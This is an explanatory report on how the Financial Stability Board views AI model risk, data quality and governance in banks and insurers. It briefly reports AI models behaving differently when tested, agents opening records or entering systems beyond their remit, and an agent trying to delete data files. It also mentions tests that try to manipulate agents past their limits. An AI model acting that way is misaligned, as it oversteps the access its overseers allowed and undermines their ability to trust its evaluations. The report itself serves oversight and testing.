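# The Financial Stability Board on model risk, data quality and governance of AI in finance

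## What is AI model risk, and why does the FSB see a danger to the financial system?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that looks for threats to the world's financial system and coordinates the work of the national authorities and international standard setters that oversee it. The G20 group of large economies created it after the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, groupings of regulators and committees of central bank experts, according to a press release from the Financial Stability Board (2024). Its secretariat is in Basel, Switzerland. The FSB's reports are not binding, so a finding changes what a bank must do only if a national authority takes it up in its own rules or supervision.

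The FSB assessed AI in finance in 2017 and again in November 2024, when it named "model risk, data quality and governance" as one of four AI-related weaknesses that could endanger the whole financial system. It published a report on monitoring in October 2025. In 2026 it drew up 12 voluntary sound practices for companies, which it put out for consultation in June. Citing a letter by the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the FSB submitted the final version to the G20 in October and that safe adoption of AI will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

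### Model risk and the four tasks

Banks, insurers, asset managers, payment firms and other financial institutions use models to decide whom to lend to, what premium to charge and which payments look fraudulent. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or because people use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. The glossary of the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) gives much the same definition.

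A hypothetical lender has $1 billion of loans and uses a model to predict how many borrowers will default, meaning fail to repay. The model predicts that 2% will default in the coming year, but 4% do. If the lender loses half the value of each defaulted loan, it loses $20 million after setting its interest rates and reserves for a loss of $10 million. The extra loss comes from relying on an overly optimistic prediction, not from fraud or a computer failure. The lender learns of the mistake only as the loans go bad, and by then it has made many more on the same terms.

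Institutions contain this risk through model risk management, the controls by which they check, approve, monitor and limit their models. Supervisors' standards typically set expectations for four tasks. In validation, people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and fit for its purpose. In ongoing monitoring, staff watch the model in use for changes, such as a shift in the kind of people who apply for loans. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened or with a known right answer; the lender would compare predicted defaults with real ones. In a data quality assessment, they check that the data behind the model are accurate, complete and relevant to the borrowers it now scores.

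### The argument of November 2024

In 2017 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) looked at the use of AI for jobs such as assessing credit, automating contact with clients and managing portfolios. By 2024 AI had spread further, and generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, had arrived. Most of it took the form of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to read and produce language. Few institutions can afford to build an LLM from scratch, so they generally use models that another company has already trained, known as pre-trained models. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) revisits the FSB's earlier work in response to these changes.

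The central term there is "vulnerability", used in a technical sense. It means a property of the financial system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and may turn a shock into a disruption. For example, heavy short-term borrowing by banks does little harm while creditors keep renewing the loans, but a great deal when they stop.

The FSB picked out four AI-related vulnerabilities for their potential to increase systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. The first is institutions' dependence on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. The second is market correlations, meaning that widespread use of similar models and data could make institutions trade, lend and set prices in step. The third is cyber risk, because AI gives criminals better tools for attacks and more places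 to attack. The fourth is model risk, together with data quality and governance. The FSB noted that none of these is unique to AI, but wider use of AI could make them matter more. Model risk is not the most pressing of the four today. In August 2026 Bailey told the G20 that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern", as Martin reports.

The case for including model risk starts with explainability, which is how far people can tell how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. When explainability is poor, an institution has more trouble judging whether a model suits its purpose, finding independent validators who know enough to challenge the developers, and tracing the cause of an error. LLMs also complicate outcomes analysis because they sometimes hallucinate, giving a confident but false answer, and because they usually produce free text, which makes an error rate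 harder to calculate, though the Financial Stability Board added that it is not impossible. Data quality is harder to assess because modern models train on huge and varied collections of data that their developers often do not disclose. AI therefore makes all four tasks somewhat harder.

The last step concerns governance, which covers who in an institution may use a model, for what purpose, and who is responsible for its use. Modern AI tools are useful and easy to obtain, and policymakers have worried that institutions will adopt them before building adequate controls. Some institutions may also lack staff with the skills to evaluate them.

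Summaries tend to omit that this claim is conditional. The FSB wrote that these difficulties could raise model risk for institutions that lack robust AI governance, and that model risk in the system could grow to the extent that AI models are harder to validate, monitor and correct. An institution that keeps a hard-to-explain model away from important decisions, or has competent staff review its output, may run no more model risk than before. It may even run less if the new model predicts defaults better than the old one did. The risk to the system therefore depends heavily on how many institutions have governance of that quality, and the FSB's discussion of model risk contains no figures on this.

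### From one institution to the whole system

A lender with a bad model loses money and may fail, but a financial system can absorb the failure of an ordinary lender. The FSB uses "financial stability" to mean the global system's capacity to withstand shocks without disruptions severe enough to hurt the real economy. Why, then, should anyone outside the lender worry about its model?

The danger comes partly from many institutions adopting hard-to-check models during the same few years. The errors in those models can stay small or go unnoticed while conditions are normal. They are more likely to surface in a crisis, because a model learns from past data and a crisis may look like nothing in those data. The Financial Stability Board wrote in 2024 that significant inaccuracies may be more likely in periods of extreme volatility. The consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible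 Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains the same warning about models trained on historical data and then used in new market conditions. In a crisis, an institution needs to find out quickly what has gone wrong, and it cannot do so if it cannot explain its model.

A recession could expose errors in the default models of many lenders at once. Each lender would see unexpected losses, not know which of its model's other estimates to trust, and cut lending to be safe. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing would then default too, adding to the losses. The lenders would together make the recession worse, even though each had acted prudently. The FSB described a similar problem with automated systems in markets. If many institutions pull the "kill switch" on these systems at the same time, the shutdown could deepen the stress.

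The argument is strongest where institutions share models or data, which links the fourth vulnerability to the second. The FSB said institutions might do so because they imitate one another, because a model may improve as more people use it, and because few models may perform well enough to be worth considering. Suppliers may also keep their training data secret, so that institutions rely on the same sources without knowing it. A shock to a group of institutions with the same models and data could then affect the group "as if it were a single institution". The FSB added that poor governance of model risk and a lack of explainability can amplify many of these problems. It did not explain how, but one way is that an institution that does not know what data its model was trained on cannot know that its competitors' models were trained on the same data, and so makes no allowance for an error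 the models share.

The FSB does not quantify how much difference sharing makes, but a simple calculation, which is this report's and not the FSB's, can illustrate it. Suppose 20 lenders of equal size each estimate next year's default rate, and each estimate has an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of *s*. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error in the average of the 20 estimates has a standard deviation of *s*/√20, or about 0.22*s*. If all 20 lenders share one model's error, nothing cancels and the standard deviation stays at *s*. If *s* is 2 percentage points, the lenders' average is typically off by about 0.45 points when the errors are independent and by 2 points when the error is shared.

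The chance that all the lenders err in the same direction changes far more. If each lender is as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, the chance that all 20 are too optimistic is about one in a million when their errors are independent, and one in two when they share the same error. Each lender's model is no worse in the second case, so a validator who examined one lender at a time would find the same *s* for each and miss the shared error.

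Real institutions fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is *s*√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/20), which is about 0.72*s* when ρ is 0.5. Errors were not fully independent in the past either, because institutions bought models from outside suppliers long before LLMs existed, and lenders in one country face the same economy whatever software they use. AI's contribution to the risk therefore depends on how much it raises ρ above its previous level.

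The FSB acknowledged in 2024 that if institutions use LLMs mainly to draft documents, educate employees and look things up, the effect on market correlations will probably be minimal. It also said AI could reduce correlations by helping investment firms tailor strategies to each client. The danger grows if institutions use the same few models to set investment strategy or manage risk.

### What evidence there is

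In its section on model risk, the FSB explained how things could go wrong but cited no bank failure or market disruption that a badly understood AI model had caused. It acknowledged how little anyone could measure. Some national authorities had data on AI use in 2024, but these tended to be irregular snapshots of narrow groups of institutions, and authorities knew even less about companies they regulate lightly or not at all. Lenders, insurers and asset managers were already using AI in their core business, but the FSB could not tell how central AI was to that business.

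South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB to examine how authorities could monitor AI adoption and the related vulnerabilities. The FSB surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. It found that a large majority of respondents collect data on AI adoption, but they do not share a definition of AI. Some use the OECD's definition or the one in the European Union's AI Act, others have their own, and a few have none. When financial institutions buy a model and then modify it, some report it as a third party's model and others as their own, so even a count of bought-in models can be misleading.

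The data are also slow and costly to gather. Fewer than half of the respondents collect them every year, and none collects them more often. Many of the surveys are voluntary, so self-selection can skew the results.

Authorities have made more progress in monitoring model risk than AI-related market correlations. Many ask institutions about AI governance, explainability and difficulties with model risk management, and several address these difficulties in supervisory discussions or reviews. Only a few collect any information on AI-related market correlations, and the FSB reported in 2025 that there was still little empirical evidence of AI-driven correlations affecting markets. It cited a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.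 This suggests that some investors rely on ChatGPT when they trade, but it does not show that they make the same mistakes.

The available figures suggest that exposure was limited, at least until recently. In a British survey the FSB cited, institutions rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, and 12% of their uses of foundation models (large pre-trained models such as LLMs). Those numbers may already be too low. By June 2026 the FSB judged that adoption appeared to have accelerated since its 2024 report, although banks remained more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions, partly because of concerns about explainability.

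For model risk, data quality and governance, the 2025 report contains three indicators that authorities could collect across institutions:

- the share of AI models in institutions' inventories of models, ideally with high-risk uses counted separately;
- trends in the number of supervisory findings about AI model risk management and governance, ideally broken down by the source of the deficiency, such as explainability, validation, outcomes analysis or data governance;
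- the degree of automated decision-making, meaning how far institutions let AI systems decide without a person involved, including in agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks of several steps with little human direction.

These indicators would improve on irregular snapshots, but each needs careful interpretation. The first measures how much AI institutions use, not how well they control it. A rise in supervisory findings could mean that institutions have become careless or that supervisors are looking harder. The third shows where an error could pass straight into a decision, but not how likely the error is. None of them would show whether the 20 lenders in the example share a model. For that, an authority would need to know how many institutions use each of the most popular pre-trained models, an indicator the FSB lists under market correlations. Even this is only a proxy, since two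 institutions can use the same model for quite different purposes.

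## Why are AI models hard to explain, validate and correct?

A lender can check a model by examining how it turns inputs into answers, or by waiting to see whether the answers prove right. The Financial Stability Board argued in 2024 that AI can make both harder.

The first way depends on explainability, which the June 2026 consultation version of the Financial Stability Board's sound practices divides into which factors contribute to an output, how much each one counts, and how these relationships vary between contexts. Explainability is a matter of degree. It differs from transparency, which is how much information about a model reaches the people who need it. Secrecy makes a model harder to explain, but a supplier could publish every number inside its model and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

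### One credit decision, two models

Suppose a lender rejects any applicant it estimates has more than a 15% chance of defaulting in the next year. One applicant spends 40% of her income on debt payments and has missed one payment in the past two years.

Many lenders would use logistic regression, an old statistical method. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With invented coefficients, the formula might be:

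ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4 + 0.05*D* + 0.6*M*

Here *p* is the probability of default, *D* is debt payments as a percentage of income, and *M* is the number of missed payments. For this applicant the right-hand side is −4 + 2 + 0.6 = −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%, so the lender refuses her. Anyone with the formula can see that without the missed payment the total would be −2 and the probability about 12%, and she would get the loan.

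A validator can learn a lot from the formula before the lender makes any loans. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 1.8 for every applicant, which is plausible. A negative coefficient would mean that missed payments lowered the predicted odds of default, which would point to a fault in the data or the method. This kind of check is part of assessing a model's "conceptual soundness".

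A neural network may take the same two inputs and hundreds of others. It passes them through layers of simple units, each of which combines the outputs of the layer before. Training sets the thousands or millions of weights that govern these combinations. No single weight gives the effect of missed payments, as 0.6 does above. A missed payment may add eleven percentage points to the estimate for one applicant and one point for another, depending on the rest of their files. This flexibility may help the network predict better, but it also means that no short list of numbers can describe the network.

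The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a retail lender whose new machine-learning model does somewhat better in tests than its old non-AI model. The new model uses hundreds of inputs that interact in complex ways, and the lender does not understand how much weight they carry. It therefore cannot fully assess whether the model is conceptually sound, and it worries about breaking consumer law. Its compliance experts find that some inputs, though harmless in themselves, correlate with characteristics the lender is not allowed to use, so it drops them. The lender also holds the model to a higher performance standard than usual, monitors it closely and keeps running the old model for comparison.

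The FSB notes that non-AI models can also be hard to explain. For example, a logistic regression with 200 overlapping inputs is hard to interpret.

### What SHAP computes, and how it can mislead

The lender in the FSB's example also uses "post hoc explainers", methods applied after a model has produced its output. One of the best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. SHAP uses the formula to assign each input a share of the gap between the model's estimate for one applicant and its average estimate for a reference group.

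Suppose a network has only two inputs, debt and missed payments, and its average estimate is 5%. The software fixes the applicant's debt, tries many values of missed payments from the reference group, and gets an average of 9%. Fixing only her missed payment gives 10%, and fixing both gives the actual estimate, 20%. Debt adds 4 points if it comes first (from 5% to 9%) and 10 if it comes second (from 10% to 20%), so SHAP credits it with the average, 7 points. The missed payment adds 5 or 11 points, and gets 8. Together they account for the whole gap of 15 points. For *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

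φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the average estimate when the software fixes only the inputs in *S*. Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, so the software normally approximates the answer for large neural networks.

The result is easy to misread as a list of coefficients. SHAP compares the applicant with an average over the reference group, some of whom have also missed payments, so the 8 points for the missed payment do not mean that a clean record would have lowered the estimate by 8 points. If the lender changes the reference group from all applicants to successful ones, the numbers change even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

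Correlated inputs cause more serious trouble. Suppose credit card limits track income almost perfectly, and the network uses income but ignores the limit. One version of SHAP varies each input independently and correctly gives the limit no contribution. But it feeds the network combinations that hardly exist, such as a tiny income with a huge limit, and a network that did use both inputs might produce almost anything for them. Another version fills in only values that are plausible given the known ones. It attributes about half of income's effect to the limit, although the network ignores the limit. A compliance officer checking whether a forbidden input affected a decision could reach opposite conclusions with the two versions.

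The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also warns in general terms that explanations can depend on assumptions and on correlations between inputs, and that some explanation methods rely on further models. In discussing these limits, it cites *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The FSB advises institutions to combine two or more methods where appropriate and not to treat any of them as a complete solution. Combining methods helps only if they have different weaknesses. Through Project Noor, the BIS and authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia aim to develop prototype tools that supervisors could use to examine banks' models themselves.

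### Who can check the model, and who can repair it?

Independent validators need much the same skills as developers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote in 2024 that workers with the skills to develop AI models were already scarce and costly, and would be more so for generative AI. An institution that builds its own models needs some of these people to build them and others to validate them. The FSB thought the shortage might hold back adoption, which would also limit the risk. But an institution can buy a ready-made model without hiring anyone able to check it.

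Complexity also limits what a validator can test. A competent statistician can rebuild a logistic regression in a few days to see whether different inputs give better results, but no validator at a bank can retrain a large LLM to see what its developers might have done differently.

AI models are hardest to correct when the correction must be made quickly. Suppose a recession begins and people with modest debts default at twice the predicted rate. With logistic regression, the lender can compare predictions with defaults at each level of debt, see that the coefficient on debt no longer fits, and adjust it. With a neural network, SHAP can show which inputs drove the estimates, but not which of the relationships the network learned no longer holds. The lender can retrain the network, though it has only a few months of recession data, or return to an older model if it kept one. The Financial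 Stability Board warns that reverting to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems.

The simpler model would probably have missed the recession too. Its advantage is mainly that it is easier to correct. Neural networks may also be more prone to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data closely but does poorly on new data. The FSB cites evidence that AI models can be more prone to it than other quantitative methods. A model that has overfitted to calm years is likely to do badly when markets turn extreme.

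### Why a language model's output is hard to score

The second way to check a model is to compare its answers with what happened. For a model that predicts loan defaults, it is clear what counts as an error, because each loan either defaults or does not. However, the results may take years, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

An LLM's summary of a loan file has no later outcome to check it against. Someone must read both the file and the summary to grade it, and two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common. The Financial Stability Board says that assessing generative AI is harder to automate and may need more human judgement of qualities such as coherence and relevance.

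It is still possible to calculate an error rate. As an illustration, suppose an institution draws 500 summaries at random and its graders find a material error in 15 of them. The error rate is 3%. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or about 0.76 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 4.5%. That is a useful result, but it leaves out several things:

- It counts a wrong date and a missing debt of $50 million as one error each. If one summary in 1,000 contains a disastrous error, a sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none.
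- It treats the graders as infallible. If they caught only 15 of 25 real errors, the rate in the sample was 5%, outside the interval.
- It applies only to similar documents, the same instructions and the same version of the LLM. The FSB notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change the output.

Grading 500 summaries at 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours, or a month of one person's work, and the institution may need to repeat the exercise whenever the supplier updates the model.

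Hallucinations make grading harder still. An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, which does not guarantee that the result is true. A false figure can appear in the same fluent prose as a correct one, so a grader who reads only the summary will often miss it. The Financial Stability Board therefore described hallucinations as difficult to detect and evaluate.

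In another of the Financial Stability Board's examples, an insurer wants an LLM to help process claims. The supplier admits that it does not fully understand how the model arrives at its outputs. The insurer adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the LLM. This narrows the range of outputs, although an LLM can still misreport a passage it has been given. The insurer also has the LLM set out its reasoning, but knows of research showing that the steps a model describes may not be the ones it used. It therefore limits the LLM to a few claims adjusters at first, has qualified staff check the output before use, and lets none of it go directly to customers.

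Researchers outside the FSB have not yet fully explained how an LLM arrives at its answers. They have also found that some models can recognise when people are testing them, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use.

AI agents are also hard to validate because they can reach the right result through improper steps. An agent might pay the right invoice after opening customer records it had no reason to open. The Financial Stability Board calls the assessment of agents "a live area of research", since evaluators must judge the actions as well as the outcome. An agent can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them. If an LLM guides the agent, a hallucination can lead it to repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or go beyond its assigned work.

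### What the FSB recommends

Three of the FSB's 12 voluntary sound practices address these problems. The details below come from the consultation version. They are consistent with the summaries of the final practices in DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026), though the FSB revised its text on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers after the consultation.

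Under sound practice 8, on explainability, an institution should consider a more explainable model if it performs about as well as a complex one. The institution can also use after-the-fact explanation methods. Where explainability remains limited, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests compensating controls, such as narrower permitted uses, comparison with a rival model, stress tests, more validation and closer human review. If these cannot reduce the risk to a level the institution accepts, it should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if that model performs worse. The FSB recognizes that the degree of explainability needed depends on the use. It suggests that better predictions may justify an opaque model for some kinds of fraud detection, while credit and insurance decisions may call for more explanation because they can greatly affect customers.

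Sound practice 9 concerns performance. Besides accuracy, it covers robustness (how well a model copes with new conditions) and stability (whether the same question gets a similar answer on different days). The FSB prefers institutions to decide what counts as acceptable before they see the results, which makes it harder for a team to excuse a weak model afterwards. Its annex gives three examples of testing:

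| AI and its use | Tests | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model that detects credit card fraud | False alarms and missed fraud against the old model; data from outside the training set; bias; changes in criminals' behaviour | None in the example |
| LLM that finds and summarises documents | Staff look for hallucinations and compare output with the source; experts grade technical topics; the same query hours or days apart | A person reviews all output before it circulates; staff follow set rules for prompts |
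| Agents that do simple operational tasks | Repeated runs of every permitted task; attempts to make the agent break its limits | No financial accounts, legal or regulatory compliance work, or contact with customers |

In one FSB case study, such testing led a large international bank to postpone a machine-learning model for its trading business and keep its existing non-AI model. The bank had expected the new model to perform better, but in tests it did not consistently do so, including on stability. The training data also did not represent the data the model would receive in use, and the new model was harder to assess. According to DIGIT, the final version also describes a large life insurer that found in tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

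Under the Financial Stability Board's sound practice 10, human oversight should match the risk. A person may approve every decision, step in only when the model's reported confidence is low or a customer becomes frustrated, or set an agent's limits and watch its overall effect. The Board also lists ways to shut a system down and to let customers appeal, and says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The final version calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

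### Can controls replace an explanation?

Compensating controls work best where mistakes are small and quickly discovered. A bank that wrongly clears a card payment often hears from the cardholder within weeks. With millions of payments, it soon has good evidence of how well its fraud model works, even if nobody can explain the model. In the meantime, a cap on the size of payments the model may approve limits the loss.

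These controls work less well for a five-year business loan. By the time enough borrowers have defaulted to judge the model, the bank has been lending on the same basis for years. Comparing the model with an older one shows where they disagree, but not which is right, and if both were trained on data from the same calm period, they may fail together. Stress tests help only with the conditions someone thought to test. A readable model can still be unsafe, but it gives a validator a chance to spot a foolish assumption before it costs money. The controls can limit how much an institution loses from an error it does not understand, but they do little to help it find the cause in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board writes that, when a model performs poorly, such controls may in many cases be "just temporary measures".

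### Can people oversee a model they do not understand?

How hard a model's output is to validate and correct depends on whether the reviewer can check it independently. A reviewer with the loan file can tell whether a summary misstates the borrower's debts, even without knowing anything about neural networks. But if the reviewer sees only that a network puts the chance of default at 20%, they have little basis for checking that estimate. They can accept it or override it using their own judgement, which may be less accurate than the model.

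Even where reviewers can check a model's output, they may stop doing so. The Financial Stability Board warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The summaries above have an error rate of 3%, which a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors cuts to 0.6%. After months of mostly correct summaries, the reviewer may skim and catch only 30% of the errors, so 2.1% of summaries go out with errors. The institution's records would still list every summary as approved by a person.

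The FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating those who approve everything. The consultation text on oversight gives no figures on how often reviewers catch AI errors, so institutions would have to measure this themselves. They could add known errors to the work and count how many the reviewers find.

The FSB considers it impractical for people to watch every AI agent decision in real time as the use of agents grows. It accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring, while the institution and its staff remain accountable. If the monitor is an AI model, the institution has to validate that model too. Logs of an agent's steps can help staff reconstruct what it did.

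## How can a firm judge the data behind a model, and who answers for a model it bought?

When a validator cannot read a model's logic from its weights, the training data are one of the best remaining clues to how the model will behave. Data also shape AI models more than older ones. With logistic regression, an analyst chooses the inputs and assumes that each steadily raises or lowers the odds of default, so the data determine only by how much. With a neural network, the data also determine which inputs count, how they interact and what exceptions apply. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board gave this greater dependence on data as a reason why data problems may be more pronounced with AI.

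Suppose a lender's system recorded a zero whenever an applicant left the income box blank. Most of these applicants had ordinary incomes and repaid their loans. In a logistic regression, the false zeros weaken the estimated effect of income, and an analyst may notice that the coefficient looks too small. A neural network can learn that low incomes are risky but an income of exactly zero is safe. It will do well in tests on data from the same system. When the lender switches to a system that records zero only for applicants with no income, the network will approve those applicants.

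The FSB named three obstacles to finding faults in a model's data. First, AI developers use collections of unstructured data, such as web pages and images, that are too large for anyone to read through. Second, financial institutions are not used to evaluating some of these kinds of data. Third, the data sources for pre-trained models are often opaque or completely unavailable.

### A bank's own records and a supplier's LLM

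A bank that trains a default model on its own loans can check the data with fairly ordinary work. With a supplier's LLM, it can do much less:

| Question | The bank's own loan records | A supplier's LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything missing? | Compare the number and value of loans with the accounts | The bank usually has no full list of sources |
| Are the records accurate? | Compare a sample with payslips and bank statements | The bank can test the LLM's answers, but not the texts behind them |
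| Do they cover a downturn? | Look at the dates and count the defaults in bad years | The supplier may say when the data end, but rarely how much they contain about past crises |
| Was it lawful to use them? | Check the bank's own permissions and the law | The bank relies on the supplier's assurances |

If the bank's records begin in 2012, it knows that its model was built without data from a slump like that of 2008, and it can hold extra reserves. The bank cannot adjust in the same way for a gap in an LLM's training data that it does not know about.

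In 2024 the Financial Stability Board could report only that many large models are "widely believed" to have been trained on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A firm that downloads a model still may not be able to inspect its training data, because many suppliers describe their models as open source but give users limited access to that data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a bank cannot use a summary to check individual records.

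Undisclosed training data can also spoil a test. A bank might give an LLM the 2019 accounts of 300 companies and ask which of them would fail within two years. The LLM may do well because its training data included news of the failures. A fair test needs documents that the LLM cannot have seen, such as private files or accounts published after its training ended.

The bank does control what it feeds into a bought model. If its document store holds both the current and the expired wording of an insurance policy, an LLM may accurately summarise the expired one. The customer then gets a wrong answer even though the LLM has not hallucinated.

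Sound practice 7, on data governance, covers these inputs as well as training data. The details of this practice and of sound practice 12 again come from the consultation version. The Financial Stability Board wants institutions to assess what data a use needs, document where the data came from, and classify them by sensitivity and risk. It also wants them to prepare the data, look for gaps before the model goes live, and watch for problems afterwards. Preparation, which includes cleaning and labelling, takes the most resources. The institution should also keep a record, known as data lineage, of how data change as they pass through its systems. In the example of the false zeros, this record could show the validator when the meaning of zero changed.

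When a contract or the law prevents an institution from examining a supplier's data, the FSB suggests that the institution assess the supplier's data governance and quality controls instead. This is weaker evidence, because a supplier can follow a careful process and still have data that do not suit the institution's purpose.

### How accurate records can produce biased decisions

In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) noted in a footnote that problems with explainability and data governance can expose institutions to legal, reputational and consumer compliance risks, but its discussion of model risk and data did not use the word "bias". In 2026, it warned that AI can perpetuate or amplify biases in its input data, and that biased outcomes can generate new data that entrench the bias.

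Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans, of which only 200 went to self-employed people. A branch with a careless manager made 100 of those 200 loans, and 34 defaulted, compared with 6 of the 100 made by other branches. That gives the self-employed a default rate of 20%. If the model has no information about branches, and the lender rejects anyone whose predicted chance of defaulting is above 15%, the lender may turn away many self-employed applicants who would have repaid.

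The 200 loans do not represent the self-employed people who now apply, even if all 10,000 records are accurate. The 6% figure may also be wrong, because the other branches may have lent only to the strongest applicants. Once in use, the model rejects most self-employed applicants, so the next set of training data contains even fewer of them and nothing corrects the estimate.

The lender could find the fault by comparing default rates across branches. It could also buy data on how refused applicants fared with other lenders, or approve a small random sample of people just above the cut-off and accept some losses to get better data. If self-employed applicants are disproportionately from an ethnic minority, the lender may also be discriminating unlawfully, even if it never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

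The FSB recommends testing for unacceptable bias in the training data, the model's design and the way staff use its output. It acknowledges that bias may be hard to detect without access to the data. A bank that bought its model can still test it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This can show whether the name affects the output, but it will miss discrimination that works through occupation or address.

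According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a bias may be justified if it fits the institution's risk appetite and complies with the law. For example, a lender might deliberately use a model that slightly overestimates losses. The FSB also noted in 2024 that AI models using a wider range of data may particularly help people with little or no credit history, whom conventional scoring often cannot assess.

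### Synthetic data and the loss of rare events

Institutions can fill some gaps with synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data. For example, a bank can test a fraud model on invented customers without exposing real ones. However, the Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that continued reliance on synthetic data reduces the information about rare and extreme events, the tails of the distribution. Data on these events may be the most valuable for a model meant to work in a crisis.

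Suppose a lender has 1,000 real loans, including one to a business that failed because of a flood. A crude generator makes a synthetic set by drawing 1,000 times at random from the real loans, with repeats allowed. The chance that the new set contains no flood loan is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If the lender draws a third set from the second, and so on, the flood loan cannot return once a set lacks it, and the chance that it has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

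Better generators do more than copy, but they also learn mainly from common cases. The FSB cited a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare cases first. Keeping real data in every round reduces the problem. A lender can also add crises to the data, but its staff can add only those they can imagine.

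The FSB also cited an estimate that developers might exhaust high-quality real data as early as 2026. That was the early end of a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, who expected LLMs to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. By December 2026, models were still improving quickly, and developers were relying more on synthetic data and on training by trial and error, using problems whose answers a computer can check. A bank's supply of loan records does not depend on public text, so the forecast matters to a bank mainly indirectly. The more synthetic text its suppliers use, the more the bank may rely on synthetic data without knowing it.

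### Who answers for a bought model?

Policymakers fear that firms will adopt AI faster than they put controls in place. A bank needs a team, a budget and several months to build a model that predicts defaults, which gives its risk managers time to intervene, but an employee can start using a supplier's LLM in an afternoon. The FSB cited a 2024 speech on this concern by Michael Hsu, then the acting head of a US bank regulator.

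Sometimes an institution uses AI that nobody there has approved. Employees may use AI without permission, which the Financial Stability Board calls "shadow AI", or a supplier may add AI to software the institution already uses. Some large international banks therefore check suppliers' release notes for AI features they have not approved.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) holds institutions responsible for the AI they use. In 2024 it wrote that institutions subject to model risk rules must deal with AI-related model risk and data problems, and that using AI "will not absolve" them of these duties. In 2026 it described institutions as accountable for AI outcomes even when another company built the AI. If a lender wrongly refuses a borrower because of a supplier's model, it cannot answer the borrower's complaint by blaming the supplier.

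This rule makes sense because the lender chooses where to use the model and can see its effect on customers, while the supplier may not know that anyone is using its LLM to assess loans. But the rule also makes institutions responsible for faults they may have no way to find.

British survey data suggest that this is common. In 2022, third parties supplied 17% of the AI uses that institutions reported to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial companies behave. In the 2024 survey, the share was about a third, and 46% of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they fully understood it. Institutions tended to understand bought models less well than their own.

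The rise may partly reflect which institutions answered. The 2022 survey was voluntary, and the Financial Stability Board noted that 58% of the institutions approached did not respond and that larger ones were overrepresented. The figures on understanding are also self-assessments. Even suppliers do not fully understand their LLMs, so a bank that claims complete understanding of one probably means at most that it knows what the LLM is for, how well it performs and where it tends to fail.

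### When the supplier will not disclose

In sound practice 12, on AI from third parties, the Financial Stability Board recommends that an institution investigate a supplier before signing, and that the contract include rights to information, access and audit. The contract should also cover data quality and security, who must keep the data up to date, where the supplier will process them, and how either side can end the arrangement. These terms matter partly because a supplier might use customers' data for purposes the institution has not authorised.

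Suppliers have legitimate trade secrets, so the FSB also looks to documents that reveal less than a full audit would. Many suppliers publish "model cards", which describe a model's data, intended uses, possible biases and limitations. Some obtain certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit. That standard covers how a company manages AI, so a certificate does not show that a particular model reads company accounts correctly. The FSB acknowledges that these documents are generally not tailored to finance.

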